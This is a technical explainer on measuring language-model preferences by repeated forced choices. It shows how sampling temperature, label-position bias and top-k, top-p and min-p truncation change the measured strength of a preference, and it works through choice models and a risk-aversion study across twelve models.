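# How sampling temperature and truncation affect measured preference strength in language models

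## From a model's scores to an inferred preference

Preference elicitation is a family of methods from psychology and economics for inferring what someone values from the choices they make. Researchers now apply it to large language models by describing two outcomes, asking the model many times which it prefers, and recording how often it chooses each one. They usually infer a strong preference if nineteen answers in twenty favor the same outcome, while eleven in twenty suggests a weak preference or none.

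Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They concluded from the answers that larger models have more coherent value systems. Other researchers have since used almost the same procedure, which makes it a good example of how a model's internal scores are turned into a number called a utility.

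### Scores, probabilities and the draw

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each token the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Logits can be negative, and they do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

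P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. At T = 1, dividing by T leaves the logits unchanged.

In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for non-specialists, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-service system with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. At temperature T = 1, logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The first probability is about 3.2 times the second, which is roughly e raised to the difference between their logits, 1.15. The other two tokens don't affect this ratio. For any pair of tokens at temperature 1, the natural logarithm of their odds (the log odds) equals the difference between their logits. Most calculations of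 preference strength use this identity.

So far nothing is random. Given the same text, the same model weights and the same numerical conditions, the computation yields the same logits every time. Chance comes in with the decoder, the piece of software that picks a token once the scores exist. Under greedy decoding it always takes the highest-scoring token, so the customer-service system would look up the order in 100 runs out of 100. Under sampling, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number and takes the token whose stretch contains it. Now the system looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100, from exactly the same logits. (Many decoders also delete the less likely tokens before drawing, which is called truncation.)

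### The forced choice

To infer a preference from a model's scores, researchers limit the answer to a single token. The question in *Utility Engineering* describes two states of the world, labels them Option A and Option B, and ends with the instruction "Please respond with only "A" or "B"." The experiment aims to measure the logit gap between the two label tokens. This description holds only when the model's reasoning mode is off. With reasoning on, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, the model generates many tokens of reasoning before its answer, so the probability of the final letter depends on text that was itself sampled token by token.

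Many models have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its letter or its place in the list. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. At 10,000 dollars it chose the money in both orders, and at 1,000 dollars it chose the car in both. They interpret the constant "A" as a sign of indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie, so they ask about every pair in both orders and pool the answers, which turns "always A" into 50/50. Pooling made the fitted utility models markedly better at predicting choices outside the fitting data, across a wide range of language models. This improvement is a good reason to pool, but it is weaker evidence that "always A" means indifference, because a fixed bias towards "A" that outweighs small differences in value would produce the same improvement.

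In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. They treat the bias as a fixed pull of this kind. They take the log odds of A over B in each order and halve the difference. Subtracting cancels the pull, because it has the same sign in both orders, and leaves the difference in value, which changes sign.

The two corrections can give different preference strengths. Suppose one option's content gives it a 1-logit lead, and the label A adds 3 logits to whichever option carries it. The better option then gets 98% of the answers when it is labeled A and 12% when it is labeled B. Pooling gives it 55%, which is the right direction but corresponds to a gap of only 0.2 logits, whereas the halved difference recovers the full 1 logit.

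*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a more elaborate design. For each pair of items, the procedure draws two random letters as labels, then queries the model repeatedly with each combination of several question wordings and both orders of the pair. It discards replies that match neither label and tabulates how often each item beat each other item.

### Counting answers and reading probabilities

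The choice share is the fraction of answers, or the probability, that goes to one option. There are two ways to obtain it, and the first is to count answers. Mazeika and colleagues collect ten answers for each order of the two options at temperature 1 (an appendix tries other temperatures), so each pair has twenty answers and the share moves in steps of five percentage points. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used the same procedure on GPT-5.1 with five answers for each order. Covering all 10,296 pairs of 144 classroom scenarios took 102,960 queries.

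Counts this small are noisy. If the true share is 70%, an estimate from twenty answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and one from ten answers about 14. The noise also makes weak preferences look stronger than they are. Mazeika and colleagues ran their analysis on a fake model that answers "A" or "B" by coin flip, and found an average confidence (the share going to whichever option is ahead, averaged over pairs) of 58.7%. Twenty fair coin flips give the leading side 58.8% on average, so the whole excess over 50% comes from the small number of answers.

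More repetitions shrink this error but don't reduce the effect of the question's wording. Mohammadi (2024) points out in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* that repeating an unchanged prompt only draws again from the same distribution. In the revised version of that paper, inserting four invisible characters after a question about two flights moved one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, a shift that repeating either prompt alone would not have revealed.

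The second method reads the model's scores directly instead of sampling answers. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, a researcher can run the prompt once and read the logits of "A" and "B". Buchanan and Foster did this for seven open-weight models, but relied mostly on repeated answers for five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some providers return log-probabilities, though not raw logits. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that log-probabilities work equally well for this purpose, because they differ from logits only by a constant that cancels in the softmax.

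Providers commonly report probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and a very unlikely answer may not be among them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, divides the unreported probability equally among the missing answers, capping each share at the smallest probability among the answers that did appear. This is reasonable for a survey average but more problematic for preference strength, because when one answer is much more likely than another, the rule partly determines the measured gap between them.

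Some probability may also fall on tokens other than "A" and "B". In the portfolio experiment, Llama 3.1 70B put roughly a quarter of its probability on such tokens. Rescaling the probabilities of "A" and "B" to sum to one corrects for this and does not change their log odds.

If the model answers with a bare letter, counting sampled answers and reading first-token probabilities estimate the same quantity. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, compared the two methods on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o in three runs of 100 questions and found overlapping accuracy. But in older models, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the written reply in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Those models are long out of date, but comparing the first token with the written reply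 takes little effort and is still worth doing before treating the first token as the answer.

### From a share to a strength

A random utility model converts choice shares into preference strengths. It assumes that each option has a fixed value, that random noise is added to that value at the moment of choice, and that the option with the higher total is chosen. A lopsided share then means that the difference in value is large compared with the noise. The two common versions differ in the distribution of the noise.

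In the Bradley-Terry model, with u_x and u_y for the values of options x and y, the probability of choosing x is

P(x over y) = exp(u_x) / [exp(u_x) + exp(u_y)]

which is the same as

ln [P / (1 − P)] = u_x − u_y

The log odds equal the utility difference. The first line is the softmax with two entries, so for a single prompt at temperature 1, the Bradley-Terry gap equals the logit gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions this requires: one number sums up each option, only the difference between the numbers matters, preferences are never circular, and each comparison is independent of the others. The book adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

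The Thurstone model, which *Utility Engineering* uses, has normally distributed noise. Each option o has a utility with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve.

Under Bradley-Terry, a 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 logits. Under Thurstone, the gap is 0.52, the point on the normal curve with 70% of the area to its left. This second figure is in probit units, which are standard deviations of the combined noise. If each option has a variance of 1, the combined standard deviation is 1.41 and the two means are 0.74 apart. These figures express the same share on different scales, so they don't conflict as estimates of preference strength, but the conversion factor between logits and probits varies slightly with the share.

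| Choice share | Bradley-Terry gap (logits) | Thurstone gap (probit units) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99/1 | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 100/0 | infinite | infinite |

Both scales stretch differences between percentages near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 logits, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4, and twenty answers are too few to distinguish 99% from 100%. Precision is modest even in the middle of the range. Fourteen answers out of twenty give an estimate of 70%, but the range within one standard error is about 60% to 80%, or 0.41 to 1.39 logits.

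Fitting many pairs together partly overcomes the limits of fitting one pair at a time. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues begin with a random set in which each outcome appears twice, fit the Thurstone model, and then add pairs in batches, favouring outcomes that have had few comparisons and whose fitted means are close together. They refit after each batch and stop at 8,965 pairs, or 179,300 answers per model at twenty answers per pair. The fit adjusts 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for every outcome, until the predicted shares match the observed ones as closely as possible. An outcome chosen in all twenty answers against one alternative can still get a finite utility, because its results against other outcomes help to determine the estimate.

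Some uses of these utilities depend only on their order. For example, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits the same kind of model, then picks outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of the ranking to test whether promising a language model a better outcome improves its work. Claiming that a language model prefers one thing *much more* than another also requires the gaps between utilities, which are meaningful only relative to the noise.

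The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed his model in 1927 for human judgements, where the noise comes from the person judging. When a language model answers with one token, the noise comes from the decoder. Buchanan and Foster show that softmax sampling is mathematically identical to adding a random number to each logit and choosing the highest total, with the temperature setting the size of the random numbers. The same logits that give a 70/30 split when sampled at temperature 1 give 100/0 under greedy decoding. Preference strength inferred from these counts therefore depends on the decoding setting as well as the model's scores.

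## How temperature rescales the gap between two options

At temperature 1, the log odds of two answers equal their logit gap. At any other temperature, the softmax formula divides both logits by T, so for a question with two permitted answers, A and B,

P(A) / P(B) = exp(z_A / T) / exp(z_B / T) = exp[(z_A − z_B) / T]

and taking logarithms gives

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = (z_A − z_B) / T

The log odds between two options equal their logit gap divided by the temperature, T. Because T is positive, dividing by it preserves the sign of the gap, so the same option is more likely at every temperature. Temperature changes only the size of the log odds, which double when T is halved.

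The same rule works on choice shares. If A has a share of p at T = 1, its odds at temperature T are the original odds raised to the power 1/T, and its share becomes

p_T = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

A 70/30 split has odds of 7 to 3. At T = 0.5 the odds are squared to 49 to 9, which is 84.5%.

| Split at T = 1 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 73.2% | 59.9% | 55% | 52.5% |
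| 70/30 | 98.6% | 84.5% | 70% | 60.4% |
| 90/10 | 99.998% | 98.8% | 90% | 75% |

A near-tie of 55/45 at T = 1 looks more lopsided when sampled at T = 0.2 than a 70/30 preference does at T = 1. Low temperatures also make clear preferences hard to tell apart. Splits of 70/30 and 90/10 at T = 1 come from logit gaps of 0.85 and 2.20, but at T = 0.2 the preferred option wins nearly every time in both cases.

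The formula describes only the split between A and B, but temperature also changes how often the model gives some other answer. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service example, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the odds of looking up the order over escalating the case from about 3.2 to 1.8, and raises the combined probability of the other two actions from 16% to 29%. A researcher has to rescale the probabilities of A and B to sum to one before using the formula.

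The rescaling formula also assumes that each label corresponds to one token, but several vocabulary entries can spell the same label, with or without a leading space or in lower case. Buchanan and Foster count seven entries as "A" for Llama 3.1 8B and add up their probabilities. The combined label behaves like a token whose logit is T ln Σ exp(z_r / T), summed over the spellings r, which varies with T. The rescaling formula is accurate when one spelling holds nearly all of a label's probability. Otherwise it can be wrong, occasionally even about which option is more probable.

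Pooling over the two orders of a question causes a larger error. In the earlier example, where the better option had a 1-logit lead in content and there was a 3-logit pull towards the label A, the better option's pooled share was 55% at T = 1. At T = 0.5, its shares in the two orders are 99.97% and 1.8%, which pool to 50.9%. At T = 2, the pooled share is 57.5%. Here a higher temperature makes the pooled preference look stronger, the opposite of the pattern in the table, because it weakens the position bias more than the preference. The formula has to be applied to each order before averaging.

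### Sampling as a noisy comparison

Sampling a single token at temperature T is exactly a random utility model, with the logits as the fixed values. The token with the highest total wins:

U_i = z_i + T ε_i

Each ε_i is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right and cumulative distribution function exp(−exp(−ε)). Buchanan and Foster prove that this procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

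The proof starts by fixing the draw ε_i of one token. A rival j loses to it if ε_j is below (z_i − z_j)/T + ε_i, and the Gumbel formula gives the probability of that. The draws are independent, so the probability that every rival loses is the product of these terms. Averaging over all values of ε_i leaves an integral, and the substitution t = exp(−ε_i) reduces it to the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, where

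K = Σ_j exp[(z_j − z_i) / T]

That integral equals 1/K, which is the softmax probability of token i.

With two options, only the difference between the two random numbers matters, and it follows a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.81 × T logits. A 70/30 preference at T = 1 corresponds to a gap of 0.85 logits. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.91 logits at T = 0.5, 1.81 at T = 1 and 3.63 at T = 2.

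The equivalence concerns how often each token comes out. Decoders don't have to add noise internally, and many draw a single random number instead. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) illustrates the equivalence with a simulated choice among five classes. Repeated draws reproduce the original distribution when the noise has scale 1, concentrate on the more likely classes below 1, and spread out more evenly above 1.

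*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) derives the same identity between noise scale and temperature for a single decoding step. It also shows that reproducing ordinary sampling over a longer text requires fresh noise at every step. The division by T therefore holds only for single-token answers. When the model reasons before answering, temperature also affects every reasoning token, so the share at another temperature is not a simple power of the share at T = 1.

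Yellott (1977) shows in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that other noise distributions give the same pairwise probabilities as the Gumbel, so choices between pairs cannot establish the shape of the noise. With a language model, the shape follows from the decoding rule.

### Why choices reveal only kappa divided by T

Suppose a model has a utility V for each option, and its logits are a stretched version of those utilities:

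z_i = κ V_i + ζ

The scale parameter κ (kappa) says how many logits one unit of utility is worth. The constant ζ is the same for every option in a prompt, so it drops out of the comparison:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = (κ / T) (V_A − V_B)

Choices depend on κ and T only through their ratio. A gap of 2 logits sampled at T = 2 gives log odds of 1, or a 73% share, and so does a gap of 0.5 logits sampled at T = 0.5. The first preference is four times as strong in logits, but a researcher who doesn't know the temperatures can't distinguish the two, however many answers they collect. The Thurstone model has the same problem, because its predicted shares don't change when every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same number.

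The same problem arises in research on human choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one item over another should not depend on what else is available. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, gave choice probabilities of this form a foundation in utility maximization. According to the Nobel Prize committee (2000), psychologists saw individual choice as inherently random, while McFadden saw it as deterministic and attributed the apparent randomness to things the analyst cannot observe about people and their options. Neither account quite fits a single-token answer from a language model, where the noise comes from the decoder.

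McFadden's formula has a scale parameter that multiplies utility and is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. As the scale approaches infinity, the modeled consumer always picks the best option, just as greedy decoding always picks the top token. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that a scale of zero gives every alternative the same probability. Researchers can estimate only the product of the scale and the utility coefficients from choices, so they usually set the scale to 1.

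Bierlaire warns that this convention does not make the scale disappear, and that the scale matters when someone applies the fitted model in a new context. A different sampling temperature is one such context. If a language model chooses one option over another 70% of the time at T = 1, a researcher who collects its answers at T = 0.5 and sets the scale to 1 will fit a gap of 1.69. Using that gap to predict the model's answers at T = 1 gives 84.5% instead of 70%.

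In marketing research, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere studied the related problem of comparing two groups of people. One group's coefficients may be larger because its tastes differ, or only because it answers less noisily. They first test whether multiplying one group's coefficients by a single number makes them match the other group's, and compare the scales only if it does. Davis, Burton and Kragt state that relative noise can be estimated only if the groups share the same underlying preferences.

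A single language model sampled at two temperatures always meets this condition, because its logits are the same both times. Doubling T should halve every fitted coefficient and leave the ratios between them unchanged. Buchanan and Foster recommend refitting at other temperatures as a check, which takes little work. If the coefficients don't scale as expected, something besides temperature is changing the answers.

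### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster's own experiment, published in July 2026, illustrates κ. Each prompt offers two annual financial portfolios and asks for only A or B. One portfolio might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The 170 portfolios have expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. For the main estimates, the researchers excluded pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, and selected the pairs that best separate the effect of return from the effect of risk.

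They assume that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − β (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, both in percentage points, and β measures risk aversion. With β at zero, only the expected return matters. A positive β penalizes risk.

For the seven open-weight models, they read the logits for 680 pairs, each in both orders, and regressed the position-corrected gap on the differences in return (μ) and in σ² + μ². The first coefficient is κ and the second is −κβ, so dividing the second by the first and reversing the sign gives β. Temperature doesn't affect this calculation because it uses the logits before they are divided by T.

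For each of the five closed models, they collected twenty answers to each of 400 pairs in each order, or 16,000 answers per model, and fitted a logit model to the choices. The coefficients are now κ/T and −κβ/T. Recovering κ requires multiplying by a known T, but T cancels in the ratio that gives β. They set both T and top-p to 1. Top-p is a common truncation rule, and setting it to 1 keeps every token. Truncation would break the match between sampling and the random utility model.

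| Model | Data | κ (standard error) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | logits | 1.482 (0.008) | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | answers | 1.044 (0.192) | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3 14B | logits | 0.632 (0.006) | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o mini | answers | 0.488 (0.058) | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | answers | 0.393 (0.006) | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | answers | 0.381 (0.046) | 0.007 |
| Qwen 3 8B | logits | 0.311 (0.004) | 0.003 |
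| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | answers | 0.284 (0.006) | 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | logits | 0.249 (0.006) | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | logits | 0.162 (0.002) | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | logits | 0.098 (0.004) | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | logits | 0.039 (0.002) | 0.009 |

All twelve models are risk averse, but β varies by a factor of nearly four across them and κ by a factor of 38. In the example above, the estimates imply that both Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B prefer the portfolio with the 12% return. At T = 1, Gemma would choose it more than 99.9% of the time and Llama about 53% of the time. Gemma's share would fall to Llama's only at a temperature of about 60. From twenty answers per model, Gemma would appear to have an overwhelming preference and Llama would appear nearly indifferent, although both rank the portfolios the same way and their fitted utility differences are within a factor of two.

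To test the method, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β and then estimated β on new pairs. The estimates were 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. The errors are small, but each target is more than three standard errors from its estimate, so the paper is wrong to place both inside the 95% confidence intervals. The paper also scores the models on six consistency indices, several of which depend on κ/T.

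The experiment used only one temperature, so the claim that β doesn't depend on temperature rests on the algebra, which is sound for single-token answers under the assumed utility function. Robustness checks of whether β is stable in other respects had mixed results. Rewriting the prompt as a compact table lowered the estimated β from 0.0091 to 0.0002 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral. The estimates for most other models changed much less.

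### Undoing a known temperature

A researcher who knows the temperature can reverse its effect by multiplying the observed log odds by T. In terms of shares,

p = p_T^T / [p_T^T + (1 − p_T)^T]

An 84.5% share collected at T = 0.5 has log odds of 1.69. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% share at T = 1. Two studies that used different temperatures can be compared this way if both report single-token answers, separate shares for each order of the options, and no truncation. If the provider sampled at 0.7 but the researcher assumed 1, every recovered gap will be too large by a factor of 1.43. With greedy decoding, researchers can recover only which option leads.

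The correction is exact for true probabilities, but researchers usually have a limited number of answers. With n answers, the standard error of the recovered logit gap is roughly

T / √[n p_T (1 − p_T)]

The approximation fails when all the answers agree, because the log odds are then infinite and multiplying by T doesn't help. For a preference that is 70/30 at T = 1, twenty answers give the following:

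| Sampling temperature | Expected share | Standard error of recovered gap (logits) | Chance that all twenty agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.6% | not usable | 75% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 0.31 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 70% | 0.49 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 0.91 | below 0.01% |

At T = 0.2, three experiments in four would produce twenty identical answers, giving a recovered share of 100%. The next possible result, nineteen out of twenty, converts back to 64%, so twenty answers cannot give the true value of 70%.

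High temperatures rarely produce unanimous answers, but multiplying by a large T also multiplies the sampling error. With plenty of answers, the error is smallest when the model picks its preferred option about 92% of the time, which for this preference means sampling at about T = 0.35. Moderately cold sampling can therefore measure a weak preference more precisely than sampling at T = 1. It does worse on strong preferences. A pair that splits 90/10 at T = 1 has a 78% chance of producing twenty identical answers at T = 0.5. A study usually contains both weak and strong preferences, so no single temperature is best for every pair.

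Fitting many pairs together eases the problem, but a pair where the model always picks the same option still adds little information. Buchanan and Foster show that each pair's weight in the fit is proportional to p_T (1 − p_T), so a pair that splits 98.8 to 1.2 counts for about a twentieth as much as an even pair with the same difference in attributes. They advise starting with a broad round of questions, then focusing further queries on pairs where the model is close to indifferent.

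### Measuring strength as a ratio

Another way to deal with temperature is to report a quantity that doesn't depend on it. Economists often divide the coefficient on a product feature by the coefficient on price and call the result willingness to pay. Both coefficients contain the factor κ/T, which cancels in the ratio. The ratio is in dollars, so it is also easier to interpret than a utility in arbitrary units.

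The simplest version needs no fitted utilities. A researcher can vary a sum of money until the model values the money and, say, a car equally. For GPT-4o, this point lies somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars, based on the answers that Mazeika and colleagues collected. Buchanan and Foster's corrected logit gap is zero at this point, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero. Temperature therefore affects how sharply the answers switch around the point, but not where it lies, as long as position bias has been removed from each order's log odds.

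Buchanan and Foster's β is a ratio of the same kind, with expected return in place of money. For a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, their estimates imply that Qwen 3 8B would need about 0.2 percentage points of extra return to accept one more point of standard deviation, and Ministral about 0.9. Halving the temperature would make both models choose their preferred option more often but leave these two figures unchanged.

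Ratios become unstable when the denominator might be close to zero. Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, show that the standard error of willingness to pay is then undefined, although common methods still give a finite number. In their example, the ratio's two coefficients each have a mean of 1 and are just significant at the 5% level. The standard deviation of the simulated ratio was 0.82 with 100 draws and 12,770 with 100 million, because a few draws had denominators very near zero. The median settled at 0.97.

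They cite an older rule that the delta method, the usual approximation for the standard error of a ratio, is adequate only if the denominator is at least 8.75 times its standard error. Buchanan and Foster use the delta method for β, with κ as the denominator. κ is well over 8.75 times its standard error for all seven open-weight models and both Claude models, but only about 8.3 times for GPT-4o, 8.4 times for GPT-4o mini, and 5.4 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The stated precision of β for these last three models, especially Gemini, deserves some caution.

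Temperature therefore cancels out of the ratio, but it still affects the ratio's uncertainty. High temperatures bring both coefficients closer to zero relative to their standard errors, while very low temperatures leave few informative pairs. To address this, Carson and Czajkowski estimate the logarithm of the price coefficient, which forces the coefficient to be positive. This gives finite confidence intervals, but the estimated willingness to pay can still be enormous if the model hardly responds to price.

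Everything that goes into a ratio must also be measured at the same temperature, and the denominator must mean the same thing throughout. Dollars or percentage points of return work well as the denominator when the options vary in them. Many of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* have no price or other shared quantity, so a researcher can only compare one utility gap with another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, changing the temperature doesn't affect whether a model's preference for x over y is twice its preference for v over w, but it can change whether the preference for x over y counts as strong.

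### Comparing kappa between models

κ is a real property of a model's answers to a particular set of prompts, namely how many logits they shift for each percentage point of return. It can be estimated separately from T because the decoding noise is known. The portfolio estimate of κ is 38 times as large for Gemma 4 31B as for Llama 3.1 8B, but this does not establish that Gemma cares 38 times as much about returns. Human choice data could not support such a claim either, because the amount of noise in people's choices is unknown.

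Those logits are hard to treat as a measure of caring. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) point out that utility has no units, so scaling up all of a person's coefficients by the same factor has the same effect on choices as shrinking the noise. They were responding to work such as *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010), which grew out of the argument that much of the apparent variation in people's tastes is a pure scale effect, with all coefficients larger for some people than for others. Hess and Train argue that when a model is designed to estimate scale, its estimate will include anything that makes coefficients rise and fall together, including real differences in taste.

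The language models show a similar pattern. Across the twelve models, the coefficient on return varies 38-fold and the coefficient on risk about 19-fold, and models with a large coefficient on return tend to have a large one on risk too. This could mean that some models have stronger preferences about money in general, or that some produce larger logit gaps on every subject. We can't tell which from portfolio choices alone. Comparing logit gaps on unrelated questions would help, but if a model had large gaps everywhere, we still wouldn't know whether it had stronger preferences or just more extreme scores.

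Fine-tuning results are a reason to favor the more modest interpretation. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same, nearly risk-neutral preference, but with κ targets of 1, 2 and 4. The estimated values were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. Training can thus quadruple κ without changing the target trade-off between risk and return. If training had hit its targets exactly, the third version sampled at T = 4 would give the same choice shares as the first at T = 1.

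κ also depends on the questions. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their selected pairs with randomly drawn ones, it rose in all seven open-weight models, by between 7% and 47%, while β changed by at most 12%. One possible explanation is that logit gaps level off as portfolios become very different, since the selected pairs were chosen to be far apart. Changing the wording moved κ by a factor of up to 1.9 within a single model. Asking four of the models to explain their reasoning before answering raised κ in each of them, from 0.039 to 0.182 in Llama 3.1 8B. Although this looks like the effect of a lower temperature, β changed as well, which a change of temperature alone could not have caused in single-token answers.

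Differences in κ of less than about a factor of two are therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models themselves. Larger differences, such as the one between Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, help predict how decisively each model will answer the same prompt at a given temperature. Even a large difference does not show that one model holds a preference more strongly than another. An indifference point or a ratio such as β is better for that comparison, provided it stays about the same when the question is reworded.

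## How truncation removes minority answers

Dividing a logit gap by T never removes an option because, as Buchanan and Foster note, the softmax gives every token some probability as long as the logits are finite. Truncation sets the probability of the less likely tokens to exactly zero before the decoder draws. If one of those tokens is the less popular answer to a two-option question, a researcher counting answers sees 100/0, whether the model's split before truncation was 99/1 or 75/25.

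### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and discards the rest. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) used it with k = 10 to write short stories. Drawing from the whole vocabulary sometimes produced very unlikely words, which damaged the text that followed because the model had not been trained on such mistakes.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, point out that hundreds of words may be reasonable at one point in a text and only one or two at another. A small fixed k makes the text bland in the first case, while a large one lets in bad candidates in the second. They propose top-p, or nucleus, sampling instead. The decoder keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability is at least p. It then divides each kept token's probability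 by that total so that they sum to one, and sets the rest to zero.

Min-p, described in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, usually 0.05 to 0.1. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 5% when the top token has a probability of 50%, and 2% when it has a probability of 20%.

The three rules treat the same four tokens differently:

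| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 50% | 32% | 12% | 6% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 53% | 34% | 13% | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 61% | 39% | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 50% | 32% | 12% | 6% |

Under top-p 0.8, the decoder keeps the first two tokens, because the first has a probability of only 50% and the second brings the total to 82%. It then divides both probabilities by 0.82, which leaves the odds between them at 50 to 32. Truncation therefore distorts only comparisons between a kept token and a deleted one, where the odds become infinite.

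### Where the minority answer disappears

Suppose A and B share all the probability and A is ahead. Top-k keeps both for any k of 2 or more. Top-p removes B once A's share reaches p, because A alone then meets the threshold. At top-p 0.9, an 89/11 split is unchanged, but a 90/10 split becomes 100/0. These splits correspond to logit gaps of 2.09 and 2.20, so a difference of about a tenth of a logit changes the measured preference from finite to infinite.

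Min-p deletes B when B's probability is less than a chosen fraction of A's. With a fraction of 0.05, this happens when the split is more uneven than about 95/5, and with 0.1, when it is more uneven than about 91/9. Nguyen and colleagues suggest fractions of 0.5 to 0.7, or higher, to keep text coherent at very high temperatures. With a fraction of 0.5, min-p deletes B at any split more uneven than about 67/33, so every sampled answer is A.

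Temperature moves these thresholds if the decoder applies it before truncating. Top-p then compares p with A's share after temperature scaling, and B disappears when

z_A − z_B ≥ T ln [p / (1 − p)]

At T = 0.7 and top-p 0.95, the threshold for removing the minority answer is 2.06 logits, which corresponds to a split of about 89/11 at T = 1. Lowering top-p to 0.8 reduces the threshold to 0.97 logits, or about 73/27. If the decoder truncates before applying temperature, the thresholds don't depend on temperature.

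| Setting | Minority vanishes beyond, temperature first | Minority vanishes beyond, truncation first |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 95/5 | 95/5 |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 89/11 | 95/5 |
| T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 85/15 | 95/5 |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.8 | 73/27 | 80/20 |
| T = 0.7, min-p 0.05 | 89/11 | 95/5 |
| T = 2, top-p 0.9 | 98.8/1.2 | 90/10 |

All splits are the model's answer shares at T = 1. When temperature is applied before truncation, the lower the temperature, the more minority answers truncation removes.

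At T = 0.7 and top-p 0.8, with temperature applied first, a 70/30 preference becomes 77/23 and a 75/25 preference becomes 100/0. No true sampling share can fall between 80% and 100%. An empty band like this in a histogram of choice shares would be good evidence of top-p truncation if there were several hundred answers per pair, but twenty per pair are too noisy to show it reliably.

The portfolio estimates in the previous section show how small a preference can be and still look absolute. At this setting, Gemma 4 31B would choose the same portfolio every time if it was better by the equivalent of at least 0.65 percentage points of return. Qwen 3 8B would need a difference of about 3 points, and Llama 3.1 8B about 25.

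Probability on tokens other than A and B can affect whether top-p removes B. An answer survives top-p if the tokens ranked above it have a combined probability below p. With 88% on A, 8% on B and the other 4% spread thinly over many tokens, B survives at top-p 0.9 even though A has 92% of the probability on valid answers. But if a stray token ranks above B, its probability is added to A's, and the total can be enough to remove B. Min-p avoids this problem because it compares B directly with the top token.

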